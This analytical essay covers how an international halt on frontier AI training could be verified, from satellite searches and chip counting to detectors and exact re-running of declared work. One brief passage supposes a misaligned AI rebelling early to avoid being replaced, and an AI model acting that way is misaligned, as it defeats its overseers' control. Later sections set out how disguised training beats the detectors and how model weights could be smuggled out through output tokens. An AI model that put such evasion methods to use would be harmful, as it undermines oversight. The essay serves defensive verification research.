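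If Christiano is right, monitoring requires much less faith in alignment than a pivotal act does. But practice on old cases would not fully prepare an inspector for a government that has invented a new way to cheat.

### What an aligned AI could change

Christiano rejects the search for a single decisive act. He isn't especially optimistic about governments, and he agrees that a policy of not building powerful AI needs a kind of coordination that has often failed when the temptation to cheat was much smaller. But he thinks aligned AI can greatly reduce the danger without any one action being decisive. It can speed up alignment research, convincingly demonstrate how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up "free energy", his term for opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

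Christiano also doubts that force is the realistic option. A company with enough power to restrict the world's computers could dictate everything else too, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how strongly they would respond. Someone would need extreme confidence about how governments behave to prefer this route to ordinary policy work, and Christiano sees no sign that Yudkowsky knows enough about them to justify it.

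Christiano doesn't mention AI inspectors, but his list suggests a reply to Yudkowsky's claim that people could already take any measure mild enough to be safe. That claim holds only if every AI too weak to overpower humanity is also too weak to achieve anything that a committed group of people couldn't.

Monitoring may be an exception, because it involves an enormous amount of dull work. If a data centre needs a million checks a day and each takes an expert two hours, the job needs 250,000 experts working eight-hour days. In practice, a government could not hire that many. An AI that did the same work would need to do the checks competently and keep doing them, which takes far less capability than taking over the world.

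Yudkowsky has a good answer to this. He thinks the problem is hard today because other developers don't want anyone to solve it, and that a shortage of labour has little to do with it. A cheap inspector is useless if a government refuses inspections, but it helps if the government would accept a limit once it was sure its rivals were complying. Nobody knows how many governments would accept a limit on those terms.

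Evidence of danger might change some minds. Critch expects AI companies to develop other surprising capabilities before they reach AGI, which they could show to influential outsiders who hadn't believed in the danger. A failed AI rebellion would also be quite persuasive. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025), a misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might rebel early, even with a poor chance of success.

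On the other hand, people often ignore persuasive evidence. When Critch suggested that humanity should prepare ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, Yudkowsky told him to start by getting gain-of-function research banned, which should be vastly simpler. (Such research gives viruses and other organisms new abilities, sometimes dangerous ones.) In 2019, Christiano thought humanity had an even chance of rising to a challenge of this size, but the response to COVID-19 made him less confident.

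An AI inspector that forgets what it sees might also be easier to admit than a foreign official. But greater intelligence doesn't guarantee that countries will consent to monitoring. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company aligns a superhuman AI and has it set up a global monitoring system. The AI has much better ideas than today's researchers, yet the system still takes substantial trust, political support and time to develop.

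A pivotal act wouldn't remove the need for monitoring. If someone burned every GPU, people would still know how to make more, so whoever did it would have to keep watch afterwards. Herd expects a realistic pivotal act to consist of hacking into rival projects and then running elaborate worldwide monitoring to prevent new ones. Both plans therefore include monitoring, and they differ mainly in who enforces the rule against unauthorized training runs and whether other countries have agreed to it.

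### MIRI's turn to a treaty

Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, now campaigns for a monitored limit. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it had once placed much more hope in using aligned AI to stop the spread of dangerous AI, because an international agreement was so obviously difficult. It changed its mind during 2023 because technical research was going too slowly, while politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. That year, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement with enforcement powers. MIRI still considered such efforts very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

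The draft by Scher and colleagues followed in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condensed it the next May. Scher and colleagues believe the halt could last for decades if necessary, and no part of the proposal depends on an aligned AI.

This concedes a good deal, because if the draft would work, governments could already stop everyone from building superintelligence with registers, inspectors and their existing powers. Yudkowsky's test for mild measures would then have a different result from the one he expected. The measure exists, and governments haven't adopted it because they don't want to. He had allowed for this possibility in *AGI Ruin*, where he wrote that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped across the whole Earth. The draft tries to stop both for AI by restricting research as well as chips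 and training runs.

MIRI has not accepted that mild measures would be enough. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a "defensive military coalition" whose members would use force against a forbidden project as a last resort. MIRI also has not accepted that an aligned AI could do the policing, because it doubts that anyone will align one in time.

It also warns that enforcement will get harder as algorithms and hardware improve. By the time somebody has built an aligned AI powerful enough to help, others may be only months behind and already have much of the knowledge and equipment they need. So MIRI can consistently hold that a halt would work today and that monitoring would fail after the first aligned AGI is built.

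The best reply is that the enforcers would have improved too. If inspectors could enforce a limit today without AI, inspectors with very good AI might later be able to enforce a limit that is harder to enforce. That depends on whether AI helps inspectors more than it helps the people hiding from them, which nobody in this debate has tried to measure.

### What the evidence has to settle

Whether others will soon catch up is an empirical question. It depends on how many chips are outside anyone's control, how quickly investigators find them, and how fast better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. If a few hundred chips in a warehouse become enough to train a dangerous AI, and nobody can find the warehouse, then Yudkowsky is right that monitoring cannot replace a pivotal act.

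Whether stopping everyone takes overwhelming power is partly a historical question. Governments have tried for decades to stop other governments from acquiring forbidden weapons, and the record shows how often they detected these efforts in time and whether pressure or sabotage then worked. It can't show whether defence would hold against weapons nobody has invented, so Tyre's argument will probably remain a matter of judgement until it is too late for an answer to be useful.

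Tests of AI systems can show how capable an inspector has to be. If models that pose little threat by themselves can reliably find disguised training runs, an AI can be weak enough to be safe and still do something that people can't do at the necessary scale. Experiments on chips and networks can show whether a government could prove its compliance without revealing its secrets. If it could and still refused, the obstacle to monitoring would be a lack of will.

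The two sides also disagree about how much failure is tolerable, and no experiment can settle that question. Yudkowsky assumes that a single misaligned superintelligence kills everyone, so a system that catches 95% of violations only delays that outcome. Christiano expects many partial measures to add up, so on his view the same system would be very valuable, especially if alignment researchers used the extra years well.

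## Field observation: finding hidden chips and data centres

How quickly investigators could find a hidden data centre depends mostly on its size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of its server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts a chip. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so a site with 100,000 chips, which draws about 140 megawatts, needs cooling equipment that shows up clearly in satellite images. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone may keep unregistered under the draft by Scher and colleagues, draw about 22 kilowatts, as much as a powerful car charger, which is too little to notice from orbit.

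The table gives some sizes in between, again assuming 40% use.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Likely signs from orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kW | 5 years | None |
| 325 | 455 kW | 90 days | Probably none |
| 5,000 | 7 MW | 6 days | Few, in an existing building |
| 32,500 | 46 MW | 22 hours | Usually cooling equipment |
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 7 hours | Cooling, generators, substation |

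A cluster of 325 chips is a serious problem for enforcers because it could break the draft's ban in three months while using only about as much power as a couple of supermarkets. The run would take about 980 megawatt-hours, roughly what 90 American homes use in a year. Satellites would be far more useful for policing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because reaching that in 90 days takes a hundred times as many chips.

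### What a satellite image shows

From above, a large data centre looks much like a warehouse, so analysts study the equipment around it. As described in its *Methodology*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, looks for cooling units with large fans, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. These signs vary between countries. In hot places, for example, the substation may be indoors.

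Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost around $140 million. A government could afford that, though images sharp enough to count cooling fans cost more. The government would probably also need AI to search images covering nearly ten million square kilometres.

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate how much computing it can support from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI multiplies the capacity of each cooling unit by the number of units, then subtracts an allowance for other heat sources, such as lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.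 The method is inaccurate when analysts misidentify the equipment. They once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied this method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern zone because it has too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. They estimated that the four densely cooled buildings in the other two zones could supply 286 megawatts to their computers.

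In satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around the fans suggest that a building is running. The ghosts appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade shows up in more than one place. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026.

Counting the chips required more guesswork, because they are indoors. Cottier and Bye assumed that chips go into use four months after Huawei sells them, and used estimates of its sales to infer which models each building probably contained. They estimated that there were about 113,000 working chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

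The estimate's 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei declared 81,000 to an inspectorate and then secretly moved a quarter of them elsewhere, the satellite images would not reveal it, and someone would have to go inside and count the chips.

Construction gives useful warning. According to the dated images in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. Chinese chips also make a site more conspicuous. Horinger's computers draw about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent before cooling, compared with roughly 1.2 for H100s, so a hidden project that relied on Chinese chips would need a bigger building or more buildings.

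But nobody was hiding Horinger. Construction began with an official ceremony, Huawei published documents about its servers, and the local government announced that one of the buildings was complete. Epoch AI also finds most sites through news stories, company announcements and social media, and buys satellite images afterwards. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* had put the figure at about 15% a year earlier. That is impressive progress for outsiders, but it doesn't measure how often they would find a site whose owner was trying to hide it. Intelligence agencies have better sources, but a government cheating on a treaty would take more care than Huawei did.

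Epoch AI also concedes it misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute. Some large buildings also lack the usual signs, such as Amazon's standard data centre, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as computers pack more power into the same space.

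The computing power of the largest known AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. To keep up, a hidden project would have to keep growing, which would make it easier to spot. But a training limit removes this pressure to grow, because it also holds back the declared projects.

### Looking beyond the images

The 2024 survey *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten ways to detect unauthorized training or data centres, and groups them by how much cooperation each requires. Investigators can use five of them without the suspected country's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence.

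Energy monitoring could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. Investigators might obtain electricity grid data by spying, or measure grid activity themselves. Economics researchers have similarly compared China's energy use with its reported growth, and suggested that the official growth figures were too high. A building's electricity supply also limits how much computing it can do. But estimates based on energy use are coarse, and according to the survey they are likely to work mainly for large violations. For example, an extra 455 kilowatts in an industrial district would be very hard to attribute to AI chips.

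Customs records can expose a country that imports far more chips than its declared data centres need. The US State Department already does something similar for weapons through its Blue Lantern programme, in which officials check foreign buyers before a sale and sometimes visit them after delivery. Banks could also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware. In the early 2010s, a bank's report of a suspicious transaction led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. But shell companies make purchases harder to trace, and customs records contain little information about chips that a country makes for itself.

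The next three methods are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, and all of them require the suspected country's cooperation. At a data centre, inspectors would count the chips, compare their serial numbers with the declared inventory, and look for signs of tampering. The New START treaty provided for 18 on-site inspections a year of American and Russian nuclear forces, and the earlier START I let inspectors stay at certain facilities continuously. Nuclear inspectors also put numbered seals on material to tell if anyone has moved or opened it. A similar seal on a rack of chips would be cheap and would work with existing chips.

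The other two methods need hardware that can report a chip's location or an unauthorized use. Most chips in circulation were not designed to do this securely, so a new agreement could not depend on these methods at first.

Using several methods together helps, because a developer has to evade all of them. If satellites, customs records and informants each had a 40% chance of exposing a project, and their chances were independent, at least one would expose it 78% of the time. In practice, a project that evades one method often evades the others. A small project in an old factory, for example, needs less cooling, fewer imports and fewer staff, so all three methods are less likely to find it.

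### Counting chips at the source

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts more emphasis on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings. It argues that secret data centres may be hard to find, and that several sites can increasingly work together as a single data centre. Chips are also closer to the activity governments want to limit, and few companies can make them.

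The low-tech version could begin immediately if governments agreed. They would declare their chips, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centres to count the chips and install cameras, so that nobody could remove any unnoticed. Other inspectors would watch the factories and register each new chip before anyone could hide it. According to the paper, cheating under a ban would probably happen in secret and perhaps at several sites, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. The paper says that most of the more sophisticated alternatives are years away from use, but that physical access can often substitute for them.

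New chips are easier to account for. The most advanced factories depend on a single Dutch company, ASML, for the lithography machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. An inspector who knows a factory's size and how many of these machines it has can calculate an upper limit on its output.

AI chips also need *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of very fast memory placed close to the processor. Counting these stacks gives a second upper limit. This would be a useful check on Huawei, whose output depends heavily on how much of this memory it can get. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Counting only imported memory would therefore become less informative, and inspectors would also need access to the Chinese memory factories.

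Chips already sold are harder to trace. Nvidia's four or five largest customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026). Those customers could therefore declare a large share of Nvidia's chips quite quickly. The other half of the revenue came from many more buyers, some of whom resold their chips or rented them out.

Estimates of the total can be very uncertain. For China, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, or about 37 sites the size of Horinger. Some of the uncertainty comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk argues that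 the US government needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require sellers of compute to establish who is using it.

Even a much better count could miss hidden chips. Supply-side accounting estimates their number by adding up the chips a country has made or imported, then subtracting those it has declared or can prove it has scrapped. The result is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can change it a lot. In a country with 3 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error would leave 30,000 unexplained, almost enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Supply-side accounting therefore can't show that no chips are missing, though it can show that a large number are.

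### How large a hidden project could become

The most detailed published estimate comes from *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen et al., 2026), a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement begins and that both governments are competent. It estimates that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% confidence interval) before the United States had unambiguous evidence of a violation.

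In one branch of the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, when the world has about 200 million. The declared projects have hundreds of times as much compute and stay well ahead. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

Even a quarter of one percent is 500,000 H100-equivalents, about six times the capacity of Horinger. At 40% utilization, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than an hour and a half. Kokotajlo and colleagues can tolerate a hidden project of this size for a while because their plan lets declared developers keep adding chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, declared developers have to stop, so the same project could build the most capable AI in the world.

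A project of that size would also be hard to hide. It would draw about 700 megawatts with H100s, and more than 200 even with chips three times as efficient. Kokotajlo and colleagues think investigators would very likely find it eventually, though they are more confident if future technology includes reliable lie detectors and AI that can inspect private records without leaking them. They describe their uncertainty about covert projects as substantial, and team members had different intuitions. The estimate can't be tested against a real case because no secret AI data centre is known.

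It is much easier to divert chips before a register exists than to remove them later from a building with cameras and seals. The United States and China could start counting chips long before they agree on a training limit, which would leave a cheater with fewer unregistered chips to hide when the limit took effect.

### Many small sites

Studies published in 2026 find that training spread over many small sites could exceed current thresholds, though at extra cost. Each site might be small enough to avoid registration and go unnoticed in satellite images.

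The draft already prohibited this kind of training, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the prohibition would have been difficult to enforce. If inspectors found one small cluster, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI therefore added a memory limit, and the draft now requires owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, even if its computing power is below the old limit.

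MIRI's simulations suggest that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. Those ratios are rough, because the simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. Still, the change seems likely to increase both the cost and the number of sites, and it puts little burden on honest owners, who only have to fill in a form and accept monitoring.

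More sites also mean more people who could report the operation. MIRI expects such an operation to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Suppose it employs 1,000 technicians and each has an independent 0.5% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that all of them stay silent for a year is less than 1%, compared with about 90% for a team of twenty. Real technicians don't make independent decisions, and some wouldn't know what the equipment was for. Still, a sprawling operation is much more likely to be reported than one run by a few loyal engineers in one building.

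Rewards could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In 2016, the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of customers' money, and the three whistleblowers who exposed it received $83 million. A training treaty might not produce any fines, so its members would have to fund rewards themselves. Someone who informs on an authoritarian government would probably also want to resettle abroad with their family.

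*Verification methods for international AI agreements* recommends offering whistleblowers anonymous channels, legal support and protection across borders, as well as money. It also notes that a determined government could stop employees from contacting anyone. Inspectors could regularly interview staff in private, but only at sites they know about. Staff at undeclared sites may still come forward, since defectors have sometimes exposed secret weapons programmes unprompted.

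Challenge inspections could then test a tip. MIRI also wants the United States and China to be able to inspect sites at random, which works well for declared data centres but poorly for hidden ones. If one building in 10,000 contained illegal chips, 1,000 random visits would have only about a 10% chance of finding them. A good tip could narrow the search to one street. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. That makes sense for locating an underground explosion, but for chips it could mean searching every basement in a large city.

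MIRI hopes that evidence from one small site would lead inspectors to the others. The inspectors would need to establish what the chips had been used for, because a room of sixteen H100s may be legal by itself, and the owner can claim the chips were used only to answer customers' questions.

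## Controlled experiments: telling training from other uses of a chip

Inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre without learning what they are used for. An owner could register all 100,000 chips, admit foreign inspectors, and still train a forbidden model on a tenth of them while using the rest to answer customers' questions. Enforcing a rule that bans training but permits inference therefore requires a way to tell the two apart.

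Training and inference differ physically. To answer a question, a model only runs its calculations forward, from input to output. Training adds a backward calculation, which works out how each number inside the model should change and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Training therefore needs roughly three times as much computing as inference for the same amount of text, and correspondingly more energy. After the backward calculation, the chip updates the model, and its power draw dips briefly because it is mostly moving data. When many chips train together, they also pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw falls during each pause and rises afterward.

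### Six layers of checking

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as described, that it complied with the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared sites. Doing three of these perfectly doesn't help much if the fourth is easy to beat, because a sensible cheater will target whichever task the inspectors do worst.

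The paper then describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips run only approved software and keep signed records of their work | Early versions exist, but a state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared work | Needs research; might fit existing chips |
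| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place, and trusted computers repeat parts of it | Needs research; might fit existing chips |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Already in use for other weapons |

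These ratings come from a literature review and 18 expert interviews, so they are informed opinions. According to the paper, states will likely be able to get around the three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems, which will probably take years. The other three layers need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

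The scheme also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 325-chip cluster that could break Scher and colleagues' ban in 90 days is well below that size, and its power use could fall within the margin of error of a large site's power meter.

### Nine readings from inside the chip

Nvidia's chips already report their temperature, power draw, clock speeds, memory use and the amount of data they send and receive. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the chip down. The readings don't include the model or its training data, so they should be easier for a company to hand over.

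In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether such readings are enough to recognise training. They recorded nine readings once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Training accounted for 867 runs, nearly half of which the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 runs used finished models, and 185 had nothing to do with AI, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

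The researchers used most of the recordings to build a *random forest* of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the readings, and the trees vote on whether the chip is training a model. On runs it had not seen, the program was right 98.2% of the time from 30 seconds of readings. It identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else. It was also more than 99% accurate on each kind of chip when built only from recordings of the other eight, so inspectors might not need a new detector for every new chip.

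Someone hiding a training run would try to fool the detector, so Rahman and Tajdari tested it against disguised runs over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, measured how often these worked, and then rebuilt the detector with the disguised runs included. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. New disguises often worked very well at first, and the original detector missed every run that used one of them. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it.

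A government that cheats won't supply examples of its disguises, so the more relevant test is whether the detector recognises a kind it has never seen. When the researchers built the detector without one whole family of disguises, it recognised that family about 95% of the time on average. Against the hardest disguises, which they designed after studying the detector's inner workings, the rate was only 43% to 87%.

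Inspectors would therefore want to keep the detector secret, but the host country will want to examine it, just as it would want to examine an AI inspector.

All these results also assume that the readings are genuine. Software on the operator's machine reports them, so an operator who controls that software could invent readings or replay old ones from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari assume that tamper-resistant hardware prevents this.

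### Probes the operator doesn't control

An inspector can measure a chip's electricity supply from outside instead of relying on the chip's own reports. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models not in its training data.

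They also recorded 680 examples of disguised training, using four disguises. For each disguise, they tested a detector built from examples of only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training for three of the disguises, but 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a test aimed at the moment when the chip updates the model raised the rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%. But they already knew about this disguise when they designed the test, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a fifth.

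The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a 90-day run to between four and ten months. The delay gives whistleblowers and spies more time to find the project, even when the disguise works.

Both of these detectors learn what training looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that checks whether a chip is doing the work its owner has declared. An inspector first records the chip doing that work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to guess in advance how training might be disguised. The monitor raises the alarm only if at least three of five consecutive readings look wrong.

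In a test on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the chip was busy for only 29 minutes of that time. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 29 minutes, but the period is so short that the true rate on a busy chip could still be as high as six an hour.

The monitor also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If an inspector forgets to record a declared activity, the monitor raises an alarm whenever that activity runs, and somebody will soon notice the mistake. But if the recording includes some training, the monitor may classify training as normal and raise no alarm, just as it would if nobody were cheating. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training. A commercial data centre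 that serves dozens of models would need a much longer recording than one chip with one small model.

An alarm from this monitor doesn't mean that anyone trained a model, because the monitor also went off almost continuously during undeclared work unrelated to AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which is a reason to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

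### What an alarm is worth

Suppose inspectors apply Rahman and Tajdari's detector, which is right 98% of the time, once to each of 1,000 clusters, two of which are secretly training a forbidden model. The detector catches 98.9% of training, so it will almost certainly flag both. It will also wrongly flag 3.06% of the other 998 clusters, or about 31. Only two of the 33 alarms, or 6%, will be correct.

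In the experiment, 97% of the alarms were real, because most of the runs were training runs. Violations should be much rarer under a treaty if the treaty is working.

An alarm with a 6% chance of being right is still useful for choosing which clusters to inspect. If inspectors chose at random, only 0.2% of their visits would find a violator. The detector makes each visit about thirty times as likely to find one, and shortens the list from 1,000 clusters to 33. But a 6% chance is too low to justify imposing sanctions on a country, let alone bombing it.

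The example also makes the detector look better than it would in practice, because the 3.06% false-alarm rate applies to each 30-second sample. A chip that inspectors monitor all day produces 2,880 samples, and about 88 would be false alarms if the rate held. In practice, inspectors have to combine many samples before accusing anybody.

Further checks can remove most false alarms. If inspectors gave the 33 flagged clusters another test with the same error rates, only about one innocent cluster would be flagged again, and roughly two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. After one more such test, nearly all the remaining alarms would be real.

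This works only if the tests' errors are independent. A customer's unusual physics simulation that resembles training now will probably still resemble it half a minute later, so repeating the same test may produce the same error. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as the chip's own readings, an outside probe and a check of the actual calculations, would be better.

Requiring several alarms also lets more violators escape. Two tests that each detect 98.9% of training will both detect it about 98% of the time. But if a disguise cuts each test's detection rate to 43%, both will detect it only 18% of the time. Inspectors would probably do best with a sensitive test to select suspects and a more thorough one to clear the innocent.

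Watching for longer helps too. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a single meter on the power supply of a whole data centre. Their program looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training and tracks it as it drifts, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training with a false alarm rate of 1%.

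The best disguise tested hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But after a full day of observation, the program caught at least 87% of the runs that used it, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. That would mean about one false alarm a day among the 1,000 clusters in the example. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

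These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulation of a building's electricity use. Other machinery whose power use rises and falls in a similar rhythm would also trigger false alarms.

Somebody then has to find out what caused each alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests first asking for an explanation. If that fails, inspectors could open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, ask the operator to pause the cluster, or impose partial penalties.

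Most false alarms should be resolved once they are explained, and an aligned AI could save people a great deal of work by looking for the explanations. It could compare each alarm with the job schedule, the customer's code and the site's power records, dismiss the ones with a good explanation, and pass the rest to a human inspector. MIRI sees potential in a similar arrangement for policing restrictions on AI research, in which reviews are automated and people step in only when necessary. The detectors in these experiments are much simpler programs, and none of the researchers tested an AI that sorts their alarms. If an AI could dismiss alarms, people hiding a training run would also have an obvious reason to try to fool it.

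### Re-running the declared work

The detectors infer what a chip is doing from indirect signs. Inspectors could get firmer evidence by requiring the operator to record its work, rerunning a random sample of that work on their own computers, and comparing the results. If the operator claims that a model gave a particular reply, the inspectors' copy of the model should give the same one.

Until recently this looked difficult because the answers often don't match exactly. Computers round decimal numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. An AI chip does billions of such additions in an order that seems to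 vary. Inspectors would therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat could exploit the tolerance.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation isn't random at all. Repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, as long as five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip;
- the exact AI model;
- the way the operator divides the work among chips;
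- the versions of the software;
- the number of requests that the chip processes together.

The main exceptions were a few software routines in which the order of addition really depends on chance. Only the last item on the list changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one extra number for each step of the calculation.

Inspectors can reproduce an operator's rounding errors without using the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In a test on part of a language model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it reproduced all 71 million intermediate numbers exactly. An operator who lies about its chips or software will usually get slightly different rounding errors, which inspectors can use as evidence.

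The imitation is slow, but random sampling limits how often it has to run. About 3,000 samples are usually enough to expose an operator that misreports one record in a thousand. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day would take about three modern server processors, or at least ten times as many with the imitation's extra work included. Even the larger number is very small compared with 100,000 AI chips.

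However, Cankaya tested only inference, on Nvidia hardware. Training uses more routines that add numbers in an order that depends on chance, although developers can choose alternatives that add in a fixed order.

A correct record may also be incomplete. If an operator really did all the work it declared, it may have done something else as well. Inspectors could try to rule this out by checking whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how well that would work on an Nvidia A100, and the answer for a power meter alone is very badly. The energy needed for one operation varied about 25-fold, depending on the number format and the values involved. In the worst case, the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden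 work might use a faster number format than the declared work.)

When the inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions and had other information about how the chip was operating, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity. If the same share applied to a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days but would need more than six months to reach 10²⁶. These checks together might therefore enforce a limit at the scale of California's reporting threshold, but they would be nearly useless for enforcing the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

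### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

Inspectors could also try to make secret training pointless by keeping the finished model from leaving the site. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a gateway for every data cable connecting a site to the outside world. The gateway sends inspectors hashes of all the traffic. They can later pick any hash and have the data behind it checked, inside a sealed facility, against the declared work.

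People can hide messages in many parts of internet traffic, including the labels on each packet and the time it leaves. The gateway overwrites unnecessary labels and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some labels must be random for security, so both sides contribute to the random numbers and neither can choose them. Glass splitters in the optical cables give each side a copy of the relevant signals. The operator can confirm that the inspectors receive only hashes, and the inspectors can confirm that the hashes are correct, without either side trusting the other's processors.

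The weak point is the text the AI sends to customers. As long as inspectors tolerate small rounding differences, an operator can hide about a tenth of a bit of information in each token, which is a word or part of a word. A site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, might be able to hide 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The two designs work much better together, because exact re-running would close most of this channel by removing the need for inspectors to accept unexplained differences.

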